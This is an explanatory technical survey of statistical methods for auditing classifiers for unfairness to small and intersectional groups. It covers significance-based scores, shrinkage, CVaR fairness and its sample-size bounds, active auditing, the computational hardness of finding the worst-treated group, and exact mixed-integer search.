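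### Counting only the certified part of a gap

The score in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* is the average of the groups' "significant excess", the part of each gap that noise can't explain. The paper calculates this excess from the size-adaptive tests' confidence intervals without correcting them for multiple testing, though it applies Benjamini–Hochberg when it counts violations. Unlike a yes-or-no flag, the score shows how severe a disparity is, so developers can use it to compare models.

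Poorly sampled groups can pass as fair under this score. The paper tested this with artificial data in which some groups had a true positive rate 15 percentage points below that of a large reference group. This table shows how often the training data gave significant evidence of a gap.

| True gap | Average number of people with Y = 1 | Share of groups with significant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 7% |
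| 0.15 | 6 | 11% |
| 0.15 | 34 | 45% |
| 0.15 | 204 | 98% |

For groups with about six relevant people, a 15-point gap was statistically significant hardly more often than no gap. Nearly nine in ten of these groups would add nothing to the score.

Collecting less data can also lower the score. Suppose a group's observed selection rate is 0.30 and everyone else's is 0.50. The group's excess is about 0.17 if it has 1,000 people, but zero if it has 20. Dividing people into more groups can lower the score too. If ten groups each have an excess of 0.10, the average is 0.10, but adding 90 intersections that are too small for any significant result reduces it to 0.01. Noise therefore makes finer groupings look fairer under this score but less fair under an uncorrected max-gap.

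The paper notes that a score of zero doesn't establish fairness, and recommends reporting the smallest gap the audit could have detected in each group. When a group is too small for statistics to be conclusive, the paper suggests examining how the decision procedure works, which features it uses and what is known about past practice. An auditor could also report the far end of each interval. For the group of 20 people above, this would show that a gap of 0.40 is compatible with the data.

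Ignoring uncertain gaps is easier to justify when training a model than when auditing one. The paper's training method, SAFER, mainly penalises statistically significant disparities. On a German credit dataset with 500 training records, almost no disparity was significant, and SAFER predicted about as well as a model with no fairness penalty. Without the significance requirement, the same penalty strength made predictions almost as poor as giving everyone a 50% chance.

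In the artificial data, an ordinary fairness penalty reduced the average observed gap in the smallest groups by 0.090 on the training records but by only 0.037 on new ones. SAFER reduced it by 0.098 on the training records and 0.071 on new ones, with similar overall predictive performance. Most of the ordinary penalty's reduction on the training records came from fitting noise.

The four approaches differ most in how they handle many groups and very small ones:

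| Method | Correction for many groups | Very small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cherian and Candès | Simultaneous bounds for certifying, Benjamini–Hochberg for flagging | Bounds too wide to certify |
| *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* | None | Rarely flagged |
| Tang and colleagues | One joint test, Benjamini–Hochberg for flagging | Outside the method's assumptions |
| *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* | None in the score, Benjamini–Hochberg for counting violations | Usually contribute zero |

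All four methods audit one fixed model. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) point out in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* that such methods leave out the uncertainty that comes from the model's training data, so an audit may not predict how the model will behave after retraining.

### Borrowing data from other groups

These tests use only a group's own records to estimate its rate. Pooling methods also use information from other groups, on the assumption that groups tend to resemble one another. The simplest kind is shrinkage, which moves each observed rate towards the average:

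pooled estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average rate,

where w = V/(V + SE²). V is the variance of the true rates across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's observed rate. The noisier the rate, the less weight it gets.

Suppose the average selection rate is 0.50 and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, so their variance V is 0.0025. Two groups each have an observed rate of 0.30.

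| | Group of 20 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SE² | 0.0125 | 0.00025 |
| Weight on the group's own rate | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Pooled estimate | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Estimated gap | 0.03 | 0.18 |

An observed rate of 0.30 in a group of 20 is more likely to come from an unlucky sample than from a true rate so far from the other groups' rates. Across many groups of 20, shrinkage reduces the average squared error from 0.0125 to about 0.0021.

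The auditor doesn't know V, but can estimate it by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the observed rates. For groups of 20, this would give about 0.015 − 0.0125 = 0.0025. Lum and colleagues use the same subtraction to correct the variance between groups.

More advanced methods shrink each group's rate towards a prediction based on related groups, rather than towards the overall average. An estimate for Black women over 60 can use data on Black people, women and people over 60. Herlihy and colleagues do this with a regression model.

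*SureMap* (2024) uses a Gaussian prior to encode assumptions about how much groups' rates vary and how closely they resemble one another. It then finds the most probable rates given the prior and the data. It chooses how much to pool by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which predicts the error of the pooled rates without using the true rates. For the simple shrinkage above, this gives a weight of 1 − 0.0125/0.015, or 0.17, the same as in the table.

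In tests on speech recognition and tabular data, *SureMap* was always competitive with earlier methods, and it was significantly better in some settings with intersectional groups. It improved further when it combined data from several clients that used similar systems, even with just one extra client. A hospital with only five patients in some intersection could therefore borrow data from another hospital's patients in the same intersection, but this could hide a disparity that exists at only one of the hospitals.

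### What pooling can hide

Pooling makes the individual estimates more accurate on average, but the largest pooled gap tends to be too small. Suppose the true rates of 100 groups of 20 people follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest true gap would average about 0.14. The largest observed gap would average about 0.34 because of noise, while the largest pooled gap would average only about 0.06. To estimate the largest true gap, an auditor can use the pooling model to generate many plausible sets of true rates, find the largest gap in each, and report the range. This range can be wrong if the model's assumptions are wrong.

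Those assumptions are weakest when a disparity exists only at an intersection. Suppose a population is split evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier has these selection rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| White | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The average rate is 0.50 for men, women, Black people and White people. A model that only adds the effects of race and sex will therefore predict 0.50 for all four intersections, and shrinking the observed rates towards that prediction will narrow the gaps between them.

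How much the model shrinks the gap depends on the amount of data and on the model's prior for interactions between race and sex. If that prior has a standard deviation of 0.03, an observed gap of 0.10 in a group of 50 Black women shrinks to an estimated gap of about 0.015. With 5,000 Black women, the estimate is about 0.095.

Adding a separate term for Black women to the model would let their rate differ from the prediction, and Herlihy and colleagues' method can do this when the evidence is strong enough. With 50 people, it usually wouldn't be, because a gap of 0.10 is only about 1.4 standard errors. If the auditor leaves the term unshrunk, the estimate returns to the noisy observed rate. The auditor can't tell from pooling whether the result for these 50 women is due to chance or whether the classifier disadvantages Black women in general.

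## Can a weaker criterion or better sampling reduce the data needed?

Testing whether the max-gap is zero or at least ε takes on the order of |G|/ε² randomly sampled records or more. An auditor with fewer records can relax the criterion, so that one badly treated group no longer decides the result, or choose whom to examine instead of sampling at random. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose doing both.

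### CVaR fairness

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of trading days. CVaR fairness is the average gap over the worst-treated groups whose weights add up to a fixed total. Monteiro Paes and colleagues adopted the definition from Williamson and Menon's *Fairness Risk Measures* (2019).

The auditor first chooses a number α, which can be 0 or anything above it but must be less than 1. Among all sets of groups with a total weight of at most 1 − α, the auditor finds the set with the largest sum of w(g) × Δ(g), each group's weight times its gap. Then

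CVaR fairness = (that largest sum) / (1 − α).

With 1,000 equally weighted groups and α = 0.9, this is the average gap of the worst 100.

The result can never exceed the max-gap. Every gap in the set is at most the max-gap and the weights add up to at most 1 − α, so the sum is at most (1 − α) times the max-gap. The result equals the max-gap when 1 − α is exactly the weight of the worst-treated group, because that group is then the only one in the set. For 1,000 groups of equal weight, this strictest setting is α = 0.999. At the other extreme, α = 0 gives the average gap over all groups.

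A group with a weight above 1 − α can't be in the set. At α = 0.9, a group with a weight of 0.15 would add nothing to the score, even if the classifier rejected all its members. The theorems below assume that no group has a weight above 1 − α.

### What averaging hides

Suppose one of 1,000 equally sized groups has a gap of 0.50, and the other 999 each have a gap of only 0.0005 because the first group shifts the average slightly.

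| α | Groups averaged | CVaR fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.0055 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

At α = 0.9, the gap of 0.50 is spread over 100 groups, so it adds only 0.005 to the score, and the other 99 gaps add very little. The score wouldn't reach 0.1 until the classifier treated about 20 groups this badly.

A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. If CVaR fairness is at least 0.1, the max-gap must be at least 0.1 too. But with 1,000 equal groups and α = 0.9, a single gap can be up to 100 times the score, so a score of 0.01 is compatible with a gap of almost 1. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) reports that CVaR might miss discrimination in the tail and that it can't describe the tail's shape.

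CVaR fairness discounts small groups much as size-weighted gaps do, but it adds up the gaps of several groups. Suppose five groups each have a 1% share and a selection rate 0.30 below average. Each has a size-weighted gap of 0.003, which passes a limit of 0.005, but at α = 0.9 they together contribute 5 × 0.01 × 0.30/0.1 = 0.15 to CVaR fairness. The auditor can notice them without including a combined group in the collection, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

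An auditor worried about a particular group can give it more weight. If the badly treated group among the 1,000 had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.001, the score at α = 0.9 would be about 0.25. This works only if the auditor knows beforehand which group to worry about.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, used CVaR to make a fairness metric less sensitive to noise. They compared how stable a model's explanations are across intersectional groups when the inputs are changed slightly at random, and reported that a CVaR-weighted disparity resisted this noise better than the largest disparity. As the noise increased, the largest disparity rose from 0.002 to 0.008 and the CVaR version from 0.001 to 0.006. The CVaR version rose slightly less in absolute terms but more in proportion, so this is weak evidence that CVaR resists noise. The comparison also tested noise in the inputs, not the sampling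 noise that makes estimates for small groups unreliable.

### A test based on pairs of records

Monteiro Paes and colleagues test only whether CVaR fairness is zero or at least ε, without estimating its value directly. The test uses an estimate of the variance of the true rates between groups.

This variance is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Among the worst-treated groups, the average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, and these groups hold a weight of up to 1 − α. It follows that

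variance between groups ≥ (1 − α) × (CVaR fairness)².

If CVaR fairness is zero, every gap is zero and so is the variance. If CVaR fairness is at least 0.1 and α = 0.9, the variance is at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The auditor sets the threshold halfway between these two values, at 0.0005, and declares the classifier unfair if the estimated variance is at least 0.0005.

To estimate the variance, the auditor needs the average of the squared rates, r(g)². Squaring the observed rates would give too high a result because of sampling noise. However, if the auditor picks two people at random from the same group, the chance that the classifier selected both is exactly r(g)². For a group with m records, s of them selected, the share of pairs in which both people were selected is

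s(s − 1) / (m(m − 1)),

and this is correct on average even when m is only 2.

Suppose two equally weighted groups have selection rates of 0.2 and 0.8. The average squared rate is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. The average rate is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. Subtracting gives a variance of 0.09, which matches the direct calculation, since each rate is 0.3 from the average and 0.3² = 0.09.

The auditor sets the figure to zero for any group with fewer than two records. To compensate, the auditor divides each group's figure by the probability that the group would get at least two records.

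### Why √|G| records can be enough

A random sample can contain pairs of records from the same group even when it is much smaller than the number of groups, for the same reason that 23 people are more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. With n records and |G| equal groups, the expected number of same-group pairs is about n²/(2|G|). If there are a million groups, 10,000 records contain about 50 such pairs, even though at least 99% of the groups have no records. With 100 times as many groups, the auditor needs only 10 times as many records to get the same number of pairs.

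For equal groups, Monteiro Paes and colleagues' upper bound on the number of records is of order

√|G| / (ε²(1 − α)) + 1 / (ε⁴(1 − α)²).

The table compares it with the lower bound for the max-gap at ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9. Both columns leave out constant factors, so the comparison is rough.

| Equal groups | Max-gap: needs at least | CVaR fairness: needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 102,400 | 1.03 million |
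| 1.05 million | 105 million | 2.0 million |
| 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 34 million |

On these figures, relaxing the criterion is guaranteed to reduce the data needed only when there are more than about 11,000 groups. With fewer groups, the term without |G| dominates, and it grows quickly as α approaches 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be worse than the one for the max-gap when α is close to 1, and they advise using the largest α that the available data allow. An auditor should choose α before seeing the results because, when the groups have equal weights and fill the set exactly, a lower α can only lower the score.

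They also proved that when the groups are equal in size, any test on randomly sampled records needs at least on the order of √|G| records. In their proof, the unfair classifier shifts some groups' selection rates away from 0.5, for example to 0.4 or 0.6, with the direction chosen at random for each group. A single record from a group is then no evidence of unfairness, because the chance of selection is 50% whether or not the group's rate was shifted. A test needs at least two records from the same group to detect a shift. Two members of a group with a rate of 0.4 or 0.6 get the same decision 52% of the time, compared with 50% in a group at 0.5.

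The paper reports that 50,000 records are enough to test 2^25.2 groups, or about 38.5 million, at ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9 with an error probability of 45%. (The formula printed in the paper gives about 2^29.9.) This figure comes from a lower bound on the error, as the limits for the max-gap do, so it doesn't prove that testing succeeds with this many groups. 50,000 records spread over 38.5 million groups contain only about 32 same-group pairs. If a tenth of the groups had rates of 0.4 or 0.6, the auditor would expect 16.06 of those pairs to agree instead of 16, so even the best test would be little better than tossing a coin.

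### What a verdict means

The test's guarantee covers only classifiers whose CVaR fairness is either zero or at least ε. Between those values, either verdict can be misleading.

In the earlier example of 1,000 groups with a single gap of 0.50, the variance between groups is 0.00025, below the threshold of 0.0005. With enough data, the auditor would almost certainly declare, wrongly, that CVaR fairness is zero, and collecting more records would make this error more likely.

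The auditor can also make the opposite mistake. If half the groups are 0.03 above the average and half are 0.03 below, the variance is 0.0009, and the auditor would declare that CVaR fairness is at least 0.1, although no group has a gap above 0.03. A positive result is good evidence that the groups' rates differ, but not that any gap is as large as ε. The test also doesn't identify the badly treated groups, and the auditor can't find them with only one or two records from each group.

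### Oversampling and group-specific sampling

Random sampling wastes records when groups differ in size. If one of two groups makes up 0.1% of the population, an auditor needs about 192,000 random records to compare them with a margin of 0.1, but only 384 when recruiting 192 people from each group separately. The auditor then has to weight each group by its population share when calculating the overall rate.

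Recruiting by group avoids the extra sampling needed to reach rare groups, but the number of records needed still grows with the number of groups. An auditor who needs 192 records from each of 1,000 equally sized groups needs 192,000 records, whatever the sampling method.

For the CVaR test, the best compromise between random and equal sampling is to draw from each group in proportion to its weight raised to the power 2/3. A group with a thousandth of another's weight then gets a hundredth as many records. The number of records needed depends mainly on a quantity called the Rényi entropy of order 2/3,

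H = 3 × log₂(sum of w(g)^(2/3)),

which measures how evenly the weight is spread. The √|G| in the bound becomes 2^(H/2), which equals √|G| when all groups have the same weight and is smaller otherwise. For example, ten independent attributes that 5% of people each have produce 1,024 groups, but most people belong to a few of them. H is about 4.2, so the groups count as about 18 equal ones, and 2^(H/2) is 4.3 instead of 32. (The other term in the bound also changes.)

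Monteiro Paes and colleagues' third scheme, attribute specific sampling, removes |G| from the bound. The auditor draws groups at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, then takes exactly two records from each group drawn, so n records give about n/2 pairs no matter how many groups exist. The required number of records is of order 1/(ε⁴(1 − α)²).

This scheme requires the auditor to be able to get two members of any group that comes up, so the auditor must know people's attributes before sampling them. Each group's weight must also be at most a small constant times ε⁴. With the constants in the proof, the scheme needs 25.6 billion records and at least 12.8 billion groups for α = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 1%. That is more groups than there are people on Earth.

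Those constants are very loose. A normal approximation suggests that about five million records would be enough if selection rates are near 0.5 and there are at least a few million groups. That is still far more than most auditors have. An auditor who accepts a larger ε needs much less data, because doubling ε divides the required number of records by 16.

### The simulations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the schemes on synthetic data. In the main experiments, ten binary attributes defined 1,024 groups. A fifth of the groups, chosen at random, had a selection rate of 0.05, and the rest had 0.50. The researchers varied how unequal the group sizes were. They compared the CVaR test under three sampling schemes with a plug-in test of the max-gap on random samples.

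They summarised each test by plotting its false negative rate against its false positive rate and measuring the area under the curve. An area of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Reported area under the error curve |
|---|---|
| Max-gap, random sampling | Above 0.3 in every setting |
| CVaR fairness, any of the three schemes | Below 0.2 with 300 records |
| CVaR fairness, two records from each group drawn, equal groups | Close to 0 with 100 records |

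Oversampling small groups worked best when group sizes were very unequal. With 512 records and attributes that 5% of people had, it kept the false positive rate below 10% whenever the false negative rate was above 20%. Taking two records from each sampled group worked best when the groups were equal. In a separate experiment with 512 groups, errors became more common as α increased, except in small samples, where there was too little data for α to matter.

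The reported areas are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the experiment with 512 records. The areas suggest that the CVaR test clearly beats the max-gap test under every scheme, but according to the description, the two performed similarly on random samples from equal groups. The near-perfect result with 100 records is also puzzling. A hundred records give about 50 pairs, so the variance estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. The true variance between the groups is only 0.032, so the area should be about 0.3.

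The simulation design also suits CVaR fairness, because when a classifier treats 204 of 1,024 groups badly, the average gap over the worst groups is almost as large as the maximum gap. The simulations didn't include a classifier that treats only one or two groups badly, which is the case that most worries users of max-gap metrics. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could overlook gaps in rare groups that the auditor never samples, and they call for tests on real data.

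### Active auditing

In active auditing, the auditor uses the classifier's earlier answers to choose which cases to submit next. This can help when the auditor already has data on many people but each query is expensive. For example, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) studies audits of language models with a limited number of queries, for two groups whose members' true outcomes are known.

Ajarra and Basu extended active auditing to more than two groups in September 2026. Their auditor can query the classifier's owner and has a pool of people whose groups are known. The auditor also knows the classifier's model class, such as linear classifiers. In the basic version, the owner answers honestly and without errors.

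Each query contains one person from every group. For each pair of groups, the owner returns the difference between the two people's decisions, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average of these differences over many queries equals the difference between the two groups' selection rates, however the auditor matches people up.

The algorithm, k-ALeBi (k is the number of groups), saves queries by skipping those whose answers the auditor can already work out. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff, and the auditor knows the cutoff is 50, 60 or 70.

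1. The auditor considers a woman with a score of 55 and a man with a score of 80. The bank would approve both if the cutoff is 50, but only the man if it is 60 or 70. The auditor asks, learns that only the man gets a loan, and rules out 50.
2. The next pair is a woman with a score of 40 and a man with a score of 80. Both remaining cutoffs give the same answer, so the auditor doesn't ask.
3. For a woman with a score of 65 and a man with a score of 80, the cutoffs of 60 and 70 give different answers. The auditor asks, and the answer settles the cutoff.

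After two queries, the auditor can calculate everyone's decision, and therefore every group's selection rate. In general, the algorithm keeps a list of "bias probes", functions that predict the differences in a query, and removes those that conflict with an answer. At the end, it calculates the disparity from any one of the remaining probes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this probe answers all but a fraction ε of possible queries correctly. The differences in selection rates between groups that it implies are then within 2ε of the true ones. This guarantee protects small groups better than learning a copy of the classifier that is accurate on average, because every query includes a member of every group. A probe that is wrong about everyone in a tiny group will therefore be wrong about nearly every query.

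The number of queries needed depends on two measures of how complicated the probes can be. One is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, D, which plays a similar role to the VC dimension for functions with more than two possible outputs. The other is the multi-star number, s, which is the size of the largest set of queries where, for each query, some probe differs from a baseline probe on that query alone. If s is large, two probes may differ on only one of many queries, and the auditor has to ask that exact query to find the difference. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs at most min(s, D/ε) queries. Ajarra and Basu also proved that any active auditor needs at least on the order of D or min(s, 1/ε) queries, whichever is larger.

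For a fixed D, this grows more slowly than the 1/ε² records per group that direct estimation takes. But a query isn't comparable to a record, because with 1,024 groups each query requires 1,024 decisions from the classifier and returns 523,776 comparisons. D and s can also grow with the number of groups. The method also doesn't reduce the number of people needed from each group. If the pool contains only five women over 60, even a perfect copy of the classifier would give a very noisy estimate of their selection rate in the wider population.

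### How well does it work?

Ajarra and Basu tested the algorithm with linear models, random forests and neural networks on three datasets, COMPAS (two groups), German Credit (four groups) and Student. After 1,000 queries, it generally had a much smaller error than direct estimation or reconstructing the classifier, though reconstruction had almost no error when it recovered the exact classifier from a finite list of candidates. For linear classifiers and two groups, the algorithm beat an earlier active method by Yan and Zhang on COMPAS, with an error of 0.00002 against 0.00005. Both errors are too small to matter in an audit. Two or four groups are also far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that make max-gap metrics hard to estimate.

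The queries are also meant to keep the owner's model confidential by showing the auditor differences instead of individual decisions. For a yes-or-no classifier, however, a difference of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions. With four groups and selection rates of 0.5, seven out of eight randomly matched queries would reveal all four decisions.

For owners who sometimes lie, Ajarra and Basu propose asking about many similar cases and taking the most common answer. This works if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being misleading, whether because the owner lied or because the cases really differ. For 1,000 queries and a 95% guarantee, their formula replaces each query with 34 if that chance is 10%, and with 530 if it is 40%. On COMPAS, with a 40% chance of an attack on each answer, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But an owner determined to hide a disparity has no reason to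 tell the truth most of the time.

The assumption about the class of models matters even when the owner is honest. Suppose the bank in the example also rejects every woman over 60, whatever her score. If the auditor considers a 65-year-old woman with a score of 75 and a man with a score of 80, both would get loans under all three cutoffs, so the auditor doesn't ask about them and may never discover the rule.

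*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an auditor who instead learns where a system performs badly. After each new result, the auditor retrains a set of neural networks to predict performance, then samples from the part of the population where predicted performance is worst. The experiments define a failure as poor performance in a subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the population, so poor performance confined to one of 1,024 equal intersections would not count.

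## Can the worst-treated group be found by computer?

Even with records for an entire population, and so no sampling noise, an auditor may struggle to find the worst-treated group because there may be too many groups to check. Calculating one group's rate takes a single pass through the records, but when Němeček and colleagues compared the residents of Hawaii and Maine on 14 protected attributes, there were 5.77 billion possible groups, more than 400,000 for every record.

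Ignoring empty groups helps only when the number of attributes is modest. Each record belongs to 2^14, or 16,384, of those groups, because a group's definition can either use or ignore each of the 14 attributes. The 13,837 records in that comparison can therefore occupy at most 227 million groups, which a computer can count. With 40 attributes, each record would belong to more than a trillion groups.

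Groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes and a cutoff are even harder to list. A dataset of 1,994 records with 18 attributes can contain up to about 10^44 different groups of this kind, so an auditor needs a way to find the worst-treated group without listing them all.

### Finding a group is a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated group is equivalent to a well-studied problem in machine learning. The two are linked because membership in a group with a large size-weighted gap (the group's gap times its share of the population) helps to predict the classifier's decisions.

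Suppose a classifier selects half of the population but only 30% of a group that makes up 20% of it. It then selects 55% of everyone else. Someone who knows only whether each person is in the group can guess "rejected" for members and "selected" for everyone else. These guesses are right 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 58% of the time, 8 percentage points better than tossing a coin. The group's size-weighted gap is 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.04, half of that advantage.

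Kearns and colleagues' proof has two lemmas, one for each direction:

- **From a group to a prediction.** Suppose the classifier selects at most half of the population, and some group has a size-weighted gap of γ. Guessing from membership of that group, in one direction or the other, is then right at least (selection rate + γ) of the time.
- **From a prediction to a group.** Suppose the classifier selects at least half of the population, and guessing from membership of some group is right at least (selection rate + γ) of the time. Then either that group or everyone outside it has a size-weighted gap of at least γ/2.

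Both lemmas apply when the classifier selects exactly half of the population, and this is the case that the equivalence theorem covers. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, derived an exact formula for any selection rate. At a rate of one half, it becomes

accuracy of the better guess = 0.5 + 2 × share × gap,

so the first lemma understates the advantage by a factor of two.

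The equivalent learning problem is weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" means the algorithm only has to beat guessing by a little. If some rule in a given collection has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the algorithm must, with high probability, find a rule with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε. Here the rules are the groups, and the labels to predict are the classifier's decisions.

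The equivalence holds separately for each population, so if a standard method such as logistic regression can solve the learning problem on a particular dataset, an auditor can use it to find an unfair group there. The auditor needs people's protected attributes and the decisions, but not the classifier's other inputs, which a company may keep secret. To audit false positive rates, the auditor does the same thing using only the records with Y = 0.

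Accuracy is a poor guide to the gap when the selection rate is far from one half. If a classifier selects 10% of people, guessing "rejected" for everybody is right 90% of the time and reveals no gap. Hsu and colleagues therefore compare only groups of the same size, because among those a larger gap always means a more accurate guess in one direction. They repeat the search for a series of sizes. For linear-threshold groups with shares between 0.1 and 0.9, 80 equal steps in size would miss at most 0.02 of the largest size-weighted gap. Němeček and colleagues instead weight the errors so that selected people as a group count as much as rejected people, which means that guessing "rejected" for everybody has a weighted accuracy of only 50%.

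### How hard is the search in the worst case?

The equivalence also means that auditing can be hard, because computer scientists had already shown that weak agnostic learning is hard for many simple kinds of rule. Kearns and colleagues concluded that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem on every population in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This applies to groups defined by combinations of attribute values or by linear thresholds.

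The even-number rule shows why searching can be difficult. Suppose a classifier selects people who have an even number of four particular attributes, out of 40 on record. Starting with broad groups and repeatedly subdividing the worst ones doesn't help, because every group has a gap of zero until its definition includes all four attributes. The auditor might have to try all 91,390 sets of four, which is feasible, but the number grows quickly if the rule uses more attributes.

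Worst-case populations can be very contrived, so Hsu and colleagues asked whether the problem gets easier when the attributes are independent and normally distributed. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish a classifier with no gap in any linear-threshold group from one that treats some group unfairly, even if the algorithm doesn't have to name the group.

Their proof assumes the difficulty of a problem from cryptography called learning with errors, which involves telling the noisy results of a secret formula apart from random numbers. They turn it into a classifier as follows:

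1. Choose secret weights and calculate each person's weighted sum of attributes.
2. Add a little noise and divide the range of the sums into narrow stripes of equal width.
3. Select the people in every second stripe.

To anyone who doesn't know the weights, the decisions look like coin tosses. Someone who does know them can put a cutoff near the edge of a stripe. Above the cutoff, the selected and rejected stripes nearly cancel out, but the small surplus that remains gives the group a gap.

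That gap shrinks as the number of attributes grows, so the result doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for finding large gaps. Hsu and colleagues found one for linear-threshold groups that contain exactly half of the population. It comes within any fixed margin of the largest gap in polynomial time, although the degree of the polynomial rises steeply as the margin shrinks. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves that this algorithm has limited room for improvement. Even for these groups, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a margin that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d), where d is the number of attributes.

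Race, sex and disability don't follow normal distributions, so neither the algorithm nor these limits apply directly to most audits. Hsu and colleagues left open whether combinations of attribute values are easier to search than linear thresholds when the data are well behaved. The hardness results show that an auditor can't expect a fast method guaranteed to work on every dataset, but not how well a method will do on any particular one.

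### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues used the search for unfair groups to train fairer classifiers. They set up a game between two algorithms. The learner wants an accurate classifier, and the auditor looks for groups with large gaps in false positive rates. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner trains a new classifier that minimises its errors plus penalties for unfairness to the groups that the auditor has found so far.
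2. The auditor takes all the classifiers from the game so far and searches for the group with the largest size-weighted gap in their average decisions. If that gap exceeds the limit γ, the auditor adds a penalty for the group.

The penalties change how much each mistake counts. Suppose a group contains 20% of the people with Y = 0 and has too high a false positive rate. With a penalty weight of 1, a false positive counts as 1.8 ordinary errors for a member of the group and 0.8 for a non-member. The next classifier will therefore tend to make fewer false positives inside the group and more outside it.

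The final product is a mixture of all the classifiers. It picks one at random for each decision, so two people with identical records can get different decisions.

Kearns and colleagues proved that a more complicated version of the game gets close to the best possible fair mixture in a polynomial number of rounds, if both players can solve their learning problems perfectly. But their formula gives about 66 billion rounds for 1,994 records, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95% confidence. They therefore ran the simpler version above, which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. Both players used linear regression, which is fast but may miss the worst group.

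Their 2018 experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 US communities. The classifier used 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor could combine 18 protected attributes, such as the percentage of residents in each racial group and average incomes by race. Most runs had roughly stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

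| | Error rate | Largest size-weighted gap found |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "not high crime" | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fairest useful mixture | 0.21 | 0 |
| Most accurate mixture | 0.12 | 0.025 |

Removing all the measured unfairness therefore cost half of the improvement over the trivial classifier. There were also many compromises between the two mixtures.

The zero in the middle row means only that linear regression found no gap in the training data. Kearns and colleagues' theorem about large samples can't show that the result carries over to new data, because 1,994 records are far too few. With 122 features and 18 protected attributes, the theorem's margin of error is about 0.7 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while the largest gap in the table is 0.025.

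### Exact search

A heuristic such as linear regression searches for a good answer but is not guaranteed to find the best one. Mixed-integer optimisation can provide that guarantee. It is a general method for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1.

Němeček and colleagues search combinations of attribute values using a yes-or-no variable for each value, such as "female" or "aged 60 to 69", which is 1 if the group's definition includes that condition. One set of constraints keeps anyone who fails an included condition out of the group, and another puts anyone who meets all of them in it. The solver searches for the definition with the largest discrepancy between selected and rejected people, which also gives the largest size-weighted gap.

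The solver avoids checking every group by ruling out many at once. It repeatedly splits the possible group definitions into two sets, for example those that include "female" and those that don't. For each set, it calculates an upper limit on the gap, and discards the set if this limit is below the largest gap it has already found.

Suppose the overall selection rate is 0.50 and the solver has found a group with a size-weighted gap of 0.02. If disabled women over 60 make up 1% of the population, no group within them can have a size-weighted gap above 0.005, so the solver can discard all of those groups together, however many other attributes there are. When no branches remain, the group with the largest size-weighted gap found is the worst-treated group in the whole collection.

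The exact search can still take exponential time in the worst case. But in the 2025 experiments, on census datasets of 13,837 to 378,817 records, the solver found the worst group within 10 minutes in all but 13 of about 250 runs. Those 13 runs all had many attributes and many records. Two heuristic rule-learning methods, Ripper and a simplified version of BRCG, never found a larger discrepancy than the exact search, and their answers could change between runs on the same data.

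Němeček and colleagues extended the search to linear-threshold groups in 2026 and compared it with GerryFair, Kearns and colleagues' software. They searched for gaps in the true outcomes of five census datasets, as if auditing a classifier that predicted them perfectly. These are the results on samples of 50,000 records:

| | Combinations of attribute values | Linear thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no variables describing the group | One per attribute value | One per record |
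| Did the solver prove that it had found the worst group? | Yes | No, not within 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) |
| Shorter searches | Same results in 10 minutes, but not always in 5 | Sometimes beat GerryFair within 5 minutes |

The search over linear thresholds never finished, but it consistently found groups with larger gaps than GerryFair did. It started from GerryFair's answer or from a logistic regression, which gave it an advantage. Even so, any larger gap means that GerryFair had missed a worse-treated group, so someone relying on GerryFair could judge a classifier fair when it isn't.

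On the full datasets, the search over linear thresholds typically reached 98% of its final value within a few minutes. On the largest, with 378,817 records, it took about 1.3 hours to beat GerryFair. The final value may still be far from the true maximum, which nobody knows for these groups.

Combinations of attribute values are also easier to understand than linear-threshold groups. In a dataset on commute times, the worst combination was white women, while the worst linear-threshold group found was everyone for whom a weighted sum of 18 features was at least −1.12. A linear-threshold group can mix parts of several ordinary groups, which makes it hard to decide what to fix.

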